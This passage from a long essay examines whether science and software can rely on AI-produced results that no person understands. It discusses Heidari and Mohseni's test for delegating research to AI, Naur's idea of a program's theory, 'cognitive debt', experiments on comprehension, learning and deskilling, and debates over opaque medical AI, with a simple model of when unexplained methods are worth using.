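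Their principle is that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding that serves human ends. "Collective" means that different people can hold different parts of it. They warn that the idea becomes empty if no one has to grasp anything, so they require the parts to be spread among people who can check and contest the whole. "Durable" means that each generation of researchers passes the ability to the next, which an archive can't do by itself.

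Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three dimensions:

- comprehension, which is being able to explain a claim along with its assumptions, methods and limits;
- critical assessment, which is being able to challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it;
- capability retention, which means that the community can go on using the skills involved without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

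Number theorists who learned the Riemann proof from Liu's text could have the first without critical assessment or retained capability. They would show critical assessment if they could find a mistake in it, and retained capability if they could rebuild the argument and use it on something new with Claude switched off.

Heidari and Mohseni value understanding partly for its own sake. They also think people need it to foresee and correct failures, including those of AI systems. Finally, they think self-government requires it, because a society must be able to decide together what to pursue, and people can't contest what they don't understand.

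From this they derive a two-part test for delegating a research task to AI:

1. **Human understanding.** Researchers may hand over the task only if scientists as a community can still make sense of the results on their own, argue for them and challenge them, and will keep the skills this takes.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people keep the judgements about which questions matter and what the findings mean. Institutions and affected communities set the goals and uses of research, while researchers decide about hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

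Applying the test to similar uses of AI can lead to different results. In a systematic review, a model can search for and screen the papers, because researchers gain understanding mainly by putting the findings together. In ethnography, the relationship between the researcher and the people being studied is the method, so replacing the researcher with a model changes the research. A model can suggest thousands of drug candidates, but a named person should choose which to pursue and be able to explain why. Researchers can leave reproducibility checks almost entirely to AI, as long as they already understand the work.

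Nobody can see whether a researcher thought about a question before asking a model, so Heidari and Mohseni prefer to test whether people can answer for their work without AI, in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. Heidari discloses that the wording of their own paper's central definition and two-part test began as suggestions from Claude. By the paper's standard, this is acceptable as long as Heidari and Mohseni can explain and defend the wording themselves.

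The first part of the test is hard to apply to an open problem. When Alpöge began working with Claude, nobody could have known whether number theorists could understand the result. If they could not understand it, Heidari and Mohseni would keep the result but label it as verified but not yet understood, and they allow an exception when the need is urgent. For open problems, then, the test is more useful for identifying what work remains afterwards than for deciding what to delegate.

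### How well the principle survives objections

People have always depended on experts, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that depending on AI is different because a human expert belongs to the community, where others can question them and argue back. If no person understands an AI's output, the community doesn't understand it either. They accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, as Ortmann argues, but say that science also aims at understanding.

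This answer is consistent, but it will mostly persuade people who already accept the principle. Someone who thinks science aims at reliable knowledge won't think anything is missing. The answer also doesn't say how many people have to understand. If three specialists master the Riemann proof, the community seems to understand it, but if all three retire without students, it no longer does. The programmer would notice no difference, at least until something went wrong or somebody wanted to extend the method.

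A critic could count AI systems as members of the community, so that their understanding makes up for what the human members lack. Heidari and Mohseni say that this would still not be human understanding, which people need in order to explain, predict and contest claims about the world they act on. Understanding that people can't acquire from a system isn't spread through the community in the sense Heidari and Mohseni require. They don't rule out that future AI systems could earn the standing of members, but say their conclusion doesn't depend on denying it.

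That reply works against a system like AlphaZero, which couldn't teach what it had learned, but it is weaker against a model that is a good teacher. If nobody alive understood some minor theorem from 1890 but a student could learn it from a library in a week, few mathematicians would call it lost. A model that could teach any result to a competent student in a week would be rather like that library. Heidari and Mohseni can answer that a company may withdraw or change its model, which is why they ask the community to retain the capability. This is a real danger, though keeping copies of models and using open ones, which they also recommend, would reduce it.

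Heidari and Mohseni also consider the objection that scientists lose understanding all the time. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. They think AI differs in two ways. In the past, when people stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists. The second difference is that earlier tools took over single steps, whereas AI can do the whole job, including the checking that would have exposed its mistakes. They add that mathematicians came to accept the four-colour proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program.

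A lot depends on the word "usually", and they don't try to count how often understanding survived or died out. Even without AI, a human result can come close to having no experts left who understand it. Mathematicians have spent decades writing a shorter proof of the classification of finite simple groups, partly because they fear that the people who understand the original will die before anyone replaces them.

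Applying this answer to open questions raises a bigger problem. On 19 November nobody understood why the Riemann hypothesis was true, and nobody did on 21 November either. Human understanding had not shrunk, and only the proportion of proved results that people understood had fallen. Heidari and Mohseni judge a practice by whether it moves the community towards or away from being able to explain and contest claims. By that measure, GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of Erdős problem 1196 was a gain as soon as Lichtman and Tao had made sense of it. The worry about losing understanding is much stronger for work that people already do and might stop doing, especially the work through which students learn.

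### Public knowledge, whoever finds it

The Oxford mathematician András Juhász thinks his colleagues often confuse worries about their own jobs with the aims of research. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he imagines cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but insist that what really matters is the deep understanding they gain from running experiments themselves. He compares those who would ban AI from mathematics with a coachman who sees the first cars and says the real point of travel is the journey. He thinks mathematics should advance public knowledge and understanding, and that it matters little whether a person or a machine makes the discovery.

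On a stronger view, knowledge serves its function whether or not anyone understands it. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* defends AlphaFold's predictions as knowledge by drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who defines scientific knowledge by its function and doesn't tie it to individual minds. Boyd notes that Bird even allows that a scientific community can know something its relevant members neither know nor believe. The programmer's test for primes fits this view, since it works equally well whether ten thousand people understand the Riemann proof or nobody does.

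But public knowledge that nobody understands is worth much less when people wanted an explanation. A patient with cancer mainly wants to get better, but a number theorist who has spent thirty years wondering why the Riemann hypothesis is true gets much less from hearing that it is. Juhász doesn't deny this. He wants people to keep the ability to understand and explore mathematics. His case for AI assumes that it produces a "checkable, human-readable proof" that others can study and generalise, whereas Alpöge's release was checkable but hardly readable.

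Heidari and Mohseni are closer to Juhász than they first appear, because they would let doctors use an AI-discovered treatment that had passed clinical trials before anyone could explain it. But they want people to keep some work for themselves even when AI would do it better. Juhász asks anyone who would exclude AI from certain problems to say what the public gains, and Heidari and Mohseni's answer is that the public keeps people who can notice and correct mistakes. They admit that time spent explaining results that already work is time not spent finding new ones. The loss of new discoveries could be serious in medicine, but it is probably shrinking in mathematics. If models find most of the new theorems anyway, someone who spends a year on the Riemann proof gives up few discoveries.

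## What do people lose when a model does the work and they only accept it?

A lack of understanding should cause trouble soonest in software, because programs often have to be updated, for example when a tax rate changes. Models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and the people who accept it today may have to change it next month. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, would stay valid even if nobody understood it, and it wouldn't need such updates.

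### A program's theory

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers mainly produce a theory of how their program deals with the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a payroll program can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the company's operations, why it is written that way, and how best to add a new requirement, such as a second pay date each month. These abilities are much like the ones Hills lists for understanding.

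Naur's best evidence is a story about two groups of programmers. Group A wrote a compiler for one language, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger one. Group B received the full code, long design notes and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of its proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and the notes discussed at length, and instead made additions that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Members of group A saw this at once and suggested easy solutions that used what was already there. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it useless.

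Naur concluded that documents can't carry a program's whole theory. To fit in a new demand well, a programmer has to see which existing features it resembles, and he thought no set of rules could capture such resemblances. New programmers therefore have to learn the theory by working with people who know it. When the team that knows it breaks up, Naur says the program dies. It may still run and produce useful results, and people discover it is dead only when they need to change it and nobody knows how to do that sensibly. Naur thought the theory couldn't be rebuilt from documents alone, so he usually preferred to let a new team throw the code away and solve the problem afresh.

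If a model writes a program and people accept it because it works, no person has ever had what Naur calls the program's theory, so in his terms the program was dead from the start.

One reply is that the model has the theory. Naur reserved theories for people because he thought rules couldn't capture the relevant resemblances, but a language model learns resemblances from examples without written rules, so his argument doesn't rule out a model having a theory. A model that can explain, justify and extend a program seems to meet his criteria. But a model that opens the code in a new session, with no record of why an earlier session chose the design, is in the same position as group B, except that it has no group A to consult.

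Another reply is that people can work out the theory later. For a 1980s thesis on program understanding, Stan Letovsky built a system that searched a program for familiar patterns and replaced each with a short reference to a library, hoping to make the program shorter and easier to follow. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that AI-written proofs may also have equivalent versions that are easier for people to understand. Sernau's rewriting of the Riemann proof shows how much shorter such a version can be.

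Tidying a model's work so that people can understand it should help more with proofs than with programs. A complete proof contains all the reasons why its theorem is true, but many of the reasons why a program does what it does lie outside the code. Suppose a billing program charges no late fees in August. A tidier version would make that rule easy to see, but readers still couldn't tell whether the law requires it, a manager asked for it or the model made it up.

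### Cognitive debt

Programmers have started to call this kind of shortfall *cognitive debt*. Some use the term for what one person fails to understand, but Storey (2026) uses it in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* for a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its own system. Unlike technical debt, which is in the code, cognitive debt is in people's heads, so a team can have clean code and still not know how to change it safely.

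Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, saw this in students building a product for an entrepreneurship course. By about the eighth week, one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. They were beginners in a hurry, but this happens to experienced programmers too. In a talk, Storey quotes Simon Willison, who found himself getting lost in his own projects after letting a model add whole features without reviewing how it built them.

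Storey doesn't think anyone has to understand a whole system. Large programs have always depended on people who each knew a part. But AI makes the gaps in understanding grow faster, and they are hard to notice. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 blog posts and other sources by practitioners, finds that cognitive debt can build up even when the code works and passes its tests. Tests can miss the problem because they check only behaviour that somebody thought to test.

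In a blog post, Storey (2026) suggests that teams could require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before release. She also warns that teams that have AI write the documentation could end up with thorough explanations that nobody has learned from.

The programmer Geoffrey Litt sets a more flexible standard. His advice, reported by Willison (2026), is to "understand to participate", which means understanding the code well enough to keep contributing ideas as the model works on it. This doesn't require reading every line. If a booking app shows travellers the wrong times, someone who knows that it stores every booking in local time can suggest a different way of storing them and think of other features the change would allow, whereas a person without that knowledge can only report that the times are wrong.

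Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a stronger claim in an interview summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*: "You can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding." He seems to have meant something more practical than the truism that nobody else can understand things for you. He said he was becoming a bottleneck because he still had to know what he was trying to build, why it was worth building and how to direct his AI agents. In one of his projects, an agent matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, which failed when somebody used two different addresses. Probably only a person with a clear idea of what the program was for would have foreseen the problem.

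In that practical sense, the claim is about the tools of early 2026 and may not stay true. Karpathy thinks everything can be automated eventually. A bigger problem is that the remark implies a person could hand over the thinking and keep the understanding. People mostly come to understand things by thinking about them, and experiments can test what happens when they stop.

### Twice the output

The best evidence against worrying too much comes from a software company that set out to double its output with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests (proposed code changes). The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI may not have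 caused all of this increase. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the researchers estimate that using AI raised a developer's output by about half.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, though one might expect it to if developers were accepting code they didn't understand. The number of reversals per developer went up by a factor of about 1.4, but output grew faster.

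This is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence about understanding, because nobody tested whether the developers could explain their code. A company reverses a change only if somebody notices a problem and undoing the change is the easiest remedy. If other code depends on the change, developers will probably write a fix instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Some of those fixes may have been for old bugs, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues say that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. A program that is dead in Naur's sense could do well on all of their measures until somebody needs to make a difficult change.

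At the company, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. They may catch as many bugs, but developers also learn about each other's code by reviewing it, and they lose that when a program does the reviewing. Human review is under pressure in other projects too. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests by people working with AI are closed without any explicit review.

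The gains were also smaller in older code, as Naur might have predicted. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in repositories (collections of code) that the company had created since 2022. In older repositories it raised output by only about 12%, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. Older code probably depends more on reasons that nobody wrote down, but the newer code also used more modern technology, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

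Borg and colleagues ran an experiment, cited by He and colleagues, that bears more directly on maintenance. Developers who extended code that other people had written with AI help found it no harder to maintain than code written without it. This is evidence against the idea that AI-assisted code is generally hard to maintain, but we can't infer much from it about code that nobody has ever understood.

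### Do people understand the code they accept?

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a language model, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted errors in the code for all three tasks and, without having warned the participants, asked them to find the errors.

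| Code | Planted errors found | Average time searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People understood code they had produced with a model less well than code they had written alone, but much better than a stranger's code. The model saved them about ten minutes of programming and added only about 30 seconds of searching when they came back to the code. At that rate, they would have to come back about twenty times to lose the time they had saved, though they would also miss more errors.

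The tasks were tiny, and participants expected the gap to grow with larger ones. The test also came soon after the programming. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% for code written with the model. Some of that advantage from memory would presumably fade. Ten participants admitted checking the model's code only superficially. One described the approach as "Tests pass, zap, done" and said it would cause them a problem later.

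Their model answered questions in a chat window. Coding agents edit the code themselves, which leaves people with less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent or a chatbot limited to short, generic snippets. The students built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses, answered questions about their own code, and then had to add features without the agent.

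Students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately than those who used the chatbot, but understood their code much less well. They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started with better code. When the researchers adjusted for that head start, the agent's users did worse. This comparison is shaky, because chatbot users who matched them on the first task were probably stronger programmers, and a short quiz beforehand can only partly correct for that. The students preferred the agent even though they felt they understood less.

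### Learning something new

An experienced programmer who doesn't understand a piece of code can usually work it out. It is more serious if people never learn how to do that. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two exercises, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

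The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the total. The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. People without AI had run into a median of three errors during the exercises, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned a lot by solving those errors. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

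How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns:

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
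| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. These groups are very small, though, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better prepared, and might have done well with any method. Everyone was also told to finish the exercises as fast as possible and took the quiz right afterward, so it doesn't measure what people would learn from using Trio for months in a job.

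Other small studies have found less of a loss. Oertel and colleagues mention one with 21 participants that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, and another with 15 in which an AI tool improved people's performance but not their understanding of the code. Studies this small could easily miss a gap like the one Shen and Tamkin found. In Contractor and Reyes's study, undergraduates had to write an essay while they learned, and those who used AI did better on later tests.

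A much larger experiment tested whether a differently designed tool could prevent the harm. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some students used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a tutor version that followed teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes.

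During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot's users scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. The tutor's users did about as well as those students, so the tutor avoided most of the harm, but its large advantage in practice didn't help them on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools taught mathematics very well. The exams came soon after practice. The tools used 2023 models, and better tutors may help more.

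### Losing a skill you already have

Research on colonoscopies has examined whether experts get worse at their work after using AI. During the procedure, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can point out suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648).

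A fall of six percentage points is worrying, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have been healthier, or something else may have changed at the clinics.

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a loss. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a growth at least 5 mm across.

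| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The evidence that the less experienced doctors learned something lasting is weak, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and the gain almost disappeared after adjusting for differences between doctors. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as bad as the Polish result. They also found no more growths with AI than without it, so perhaps they had never come to depend on it. The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest, and it remains uncertain whether AI makes experienced endoscopists worse.

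### Which ways of working keep understanding?

The most reliable evidence comes from experiments that assigned people to different tools, because people who choose to use AI in different ways also differ in other respects. Bastani and colleagues' tutor and Balepur and colleagues' chatbot left users with part of the work. Those users did better on later tests of learning or comprehension than people whose tools gave answers or edited the code. Some correlations also fit this result. Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, those who pasted in the task as a prompt or accepted edits automatically understood their code less well.

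Putting in more effort doesn't guarantee that people learn more. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer, but they did no better on the quiz. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code worked the longest and learned the least. Effort seems to help when it goes into working out why the code does what it does.

Programmers have their own ways of doing this. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' participants ask for smaller pieces of code at a time. In *Read Less, Steer More*, the programmer who blogs as ezyang advises beginners who want to understand their code line by line to treat the AI as a very fast typist. The advice is to tell it exactly how they want things, make it justify anything odd and, at least for a while, approve every edit themselves. The result is then much easier to read because they have already made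 most of the decisions in it. Nobody has tested this advice in an experiment, and following it means giving up some of the speed that draws people to agents.

### If the tool is always at hand

Few people mind losing a skill that they will never need again. For endoscopists, a rough calculation shows how often AI would have to be available for its benefits to outweigh the loss of skill. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. Suppose that using AI also lowers doctors' detection rate by six percentage points whenever they work without it, as the Polish figures suggest. They would still find adenomas in more patients overall than if they had never used AI, as long as they had it for more than about a third of their examinations. But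 if AI doesn't improve their detection rate, as with the experienced Norwegian doctors, there is no gain in detection to offset any loss of skill.

This calculation covers only the times when the tool is missing, but people also need skill when the tool is there and wrong. Six of Oertel and colleagues' participants described getting stuck in a loop where they pasted an error message into a model, got new code that also failed, and pasted in the next error message. This should happen less often as models improve. Karpathy said that after the models of December 2025 came out, he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. But people who hardly ever have to correct a model also get little practice for the times when they must.

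How much the loss matters also depends on what people want. A shop owner who needs a booking page may lose nothing they care about by never understanding its code. A programmer who wants to decide how the software should change next loses a lot, even if the model never makes a mistake, because, as Litt points out, they will have fewer ideas to contribute.

Learners are in the worst position to judge what they are giving up. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that in controlled experiments, people's later ability without AI is often unchanged or lower, depending on how they used it, but does not present this as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale. Records of AI use mostly show people using skills they already have, and reveal little about whether beginners are gaining new ones. A company can see within a month that its junior programmers are producing twice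 as much code, but it may take years to find out whether they are learning enough to replace the senior ones.

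## When is it right to act on something nobody understands?

Doctors prescribe lithium to steady the moods of people with bipolar disorder, and after more than half a century nobody is sure how it works. Heidari and Mohseni point out that surgeons also relied on general anaesthesia for more than a century without knowing how it worked. Hardly anyone thinks they should have kept operating on conscious patients until a chemist could explain ether. A surgeon could see within minutes whether a patient was asleep, and the patient normally woke up afterwards.

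In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used similar cases to defend opaque AI in medicine. People expect experts to explain their advice, and structural engineers usually can, because they know nearly everything that affects whether a bridge will stand. London thinks medicine is different because so much about the body is still unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain.

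London adds that explanations have sometimes badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false, but by then many women had had more drastic surgery than they needed.

New drugs usually come with a plausible explanation of why they should work, but most fail. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of drugs that enter human trials pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second, and 25–30% of those pass the third, so only about 6–7% pass all three.

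London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. If a hospital chose a less accurate system because doctors could follow its reasoning, some patients would go undiagnosed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", but would restrict each system to the decisions researchers had tested it on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

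### Is an opaque model like a drug?

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that the comparison with lithium fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works but does know they chose it because the patient has unstable moods and lithium helped similar people in trials. If an opaque model recommends a treatment, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient mattered. The doctor then can't properly answer the patient's questions or help the patient weigh the alternatives.

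Chan would let doctors use opaque models in two situations. The first is when the doctor can independently confirm the model's suggestion, so the model serves as a "co-pilot", like a spellchecker. The second is when patients are so ill that they have little to lose, and they consent to the model's use.

Chan is right that not knowing how a treatment works differs from not knowing why a system chose it, but much of London's argument still holds. If a model finds a new drug and trials show that it works, doctors are in the same position as with lithium, and how the model found it no longer matters much. Researchers could also run a trial of a model that picks treatments, by randomly assigning some patients to doctors who follow its advice. A good result would be a strong reason to follow the advice, although doctors still couldn't tell a patient much about why the model chose a particular treatment.

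A drug also stays the same while doctors use it. *Lost in digitalization* (Stier, 2026) contrasts this with AI systems that keep learning from new data after approval, so a trial of last year's version may not apply to this year's. Even a system that has stopped learning may draw on new kinds of data. These are good reasons to keep the system and its data sources unchanged between updates, and to test it again after each one. Stier also objects that success with a population doesn't show that a system will help a particular patient. That is true, but it is also true of lithium, which doesn't help everyone who takes it.

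The most accurate system may not lead to the most accurate care, because doctors may not follow it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, and that this gives designers a reason to build them. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. An opaque system is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 40% of cases, so patients get the right decision 86% of the time. A clearer system that was right 90% of the time, and that doctors followed in 80% of cases, would raise this to 88%. With different numbers the opaque system would do better, and doctors might come to trust it more as its record grew.

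An explanation added afterwards might give doctors some of the benefits of both. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who use AI more accurate. But a plausible explanation can also make people too confident in a wrong answer, so researchers would have to test the explanations as well. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

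### The cost of waiting and the cost of not knowing

If a treatment would save 2,000 lives a year and scientists need ten years to explain it, 20,000 people will die if we wait for the explanation. Nobody would die from a similar wait in mathematics, but people would have to keep treating the Riemann hypothesis as an assumption even if they knew it was true.

When people act on a result without an explanation, nobody can say when it will stop holding. Jeannot (2026) notes in *The Industrialization of Research* that scientists can argue about theories they can follow, extend them and "know when they break". Without such a theory, people may learn that conditions have changed only when the failures start.

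One of London's own examples shows how this can happen. A neural network was more accurate than the alternatives at predicting which pneumonia patients would die, but it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. The data supported this because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could safely go home, it would have taken away the care that lowered these patients' risk.

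London argues that people should use a system only for the kind of decision they have tested it on. That seems right, but only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could see that predicting deaths under normal care is a different task from deciding who needs care. People can more safely rely on a system they can't fully explain if they understand the setting in which it works. For example, doctors don't know how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body. They can predict that dehydration may raise it to a dangerous level, so they check how much is in patients' blood.

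### When the unexplained method is better

Suppose an unexplained method succeeds 90% of the time in the conditions people tested, but only 30% of the time if conditions change without anyone noticing. An understood method succeeds 80% of the time either way. If the chance of an unnoticed change is *q*, the unexplained method's overall success rate is

90(1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 90 − 60*q* per cent.

The unexplained method succeeds more than 80% of the time only if *q* is less than one in six. It is the better choice when *q* is one in ten, because it succeeds 84% of the time, but the worse choice when *q* is one in four and its success rate falls to 75%.

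The threshold rises a lot if people can notice the change and go back to the understood method. Suppose they notice after a tenth of the affected cases. The other nine-tenths then get the understood method, so the success rate after a change is 75% instead of 30%. This makes the unexplained method the better starting point unless the chance of a change is above two in three.

The calculation so far treats all failures as equally bad. If each failure after a change does three times as much harm as an ordinary one, perhaps because nobody can undo it, the threshold falls to one in twenty.

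| What happens if conditions change | The unexplained method is better if the chance of a change is below |
|---|---|
| Nobody notices | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| People notice after half of the affected cases and switch | 2 in 7 (29%) |
| People notice after a tenth of the affected cases and switch | 2 in 3 (67%) |
| Nobody notices, and each failure does three times the harm | 1 in 20 (5%) |

Relying on an unexplained method is more reasonable when people can observe the outcomes, reverse the errors and fall back on something else that works. It also helps if they use the method in conditions like those they tested it in, because its performance is then less likely to change.

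How quickly people can observe outcomes makes a big difference. If a method that normally succeeds 90% of the time fails at least four times in ten cases, something has probably changed, because bad luck alone would cause this only about 1.3% of the time. If the success rate has really fallen to 30%, ten cases will include at least four failures about 99% of the time. A surgeon using a new anaesthetic would have ten results within days, but a doctor using a drug to prevent dementia might wait fifteen years, while thousands more people started taking it.

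A fallback also has to keep working. A hospital that switches to an AI system for reading scans can go back to its radiologists only if they still read enough scans to stay skilled. Otherwise the understood method that succeeded 80% of the time in the calculation may succeed only 60% of the time when the hospital needs it.

The chance of a change is the weakest part of the calculation, because people who don't know why a method works often don't know which changes would matter. Even if they test it in as many different settings as possible, they may miss the change that matters. The understood method's steady 80% is also an idealisation. Surgeons thought they understood why radical mastectomy worked, but their explanation was wrong. A false explanation can be worse than none, because it can make people stop checking.

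By this reasoning, a formal proof is unusually safe to rely on. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, no change in conditions will make it false, although someone could still apply it to a case it doesn't cover.

### An enzyme system with no known function

In a harder case from biology, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude agents had found an unusual enzyme system in DNA databases, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an array of repeated DNA resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that people adapted for gene editing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that an agent spotted the repeats by eye. The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, according to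 Reuters' *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026). By early October the discovery had become controversial, as Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, and nobody yet knew what the system was for.

Anthropic's research group has its own laboratory, where it tests the agents' hypotheses by experiment. Studying an unexplained enzyme in the laboratory is easy to justify, because biologists can observe the results and a failed experiment mostly wastes time and money. Using the enzyme to edit a patient's genes would be much harder to justify, because a wrong edit may be impossible to undo and the harm might not appear for years.

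Anthropic compares the discovery to earlier ones that became standard tools, such as restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific short sequences, and Taq polymerase, which copies DNA at high temperatures. Biologists could rely on these enzymes without explaining every detail of how they work, because they knew what the enzymes did and could check the results. They have to find out what the new system does before they can rely on it in the same way.

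AI has not yet produced a drug like lithium, which works although nobody fully understands how. In September 2026, AI was still not driving drug development (Primack and Rychlewski, *AI is not yet driving drug development*, 2026), and as of October, AIAIAI.FYI lists no AI-discovered drug with full US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval. The closest is zasocitinib, and the FDA is expected to decide on it in early 2027. Its developers used both machine learning and physics-based simulation, and people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered. How it works isn't a mystery either, since it blocks TYK2, an already known immune-system enzyme.

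### Labelling what nobody can explain

Heidari and Mohseni, whose two-part test is whether people still understand research and direct it, accept that people will use some findings before anyone understands them. They want the scientific record to show which ones. They call a finding *verified* if people have checked it by accepted methods, such as replication or formal proof, and *understood* if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. A paper reporting a result found by AI would have to state whether any human can explain why it holds.

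Papers that rely on a result nobody can explain would also have to say so. On 21 November 2026, for example, a paper about the programmer's test for primes would have had to state that the test depended on a theorem nobody could explain. Without this rule, a later paper could cite the first one without mentioning the problem, and after a few more citations nobody would remember that the theorem was unexplained.

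A yes-or-no label would be awkward for the Riemann proof, though, because specialists could soon explain the end of the argument but little of the middle. A list of the parts people can explain would be more useful, but somebody would have to keep it up to date.

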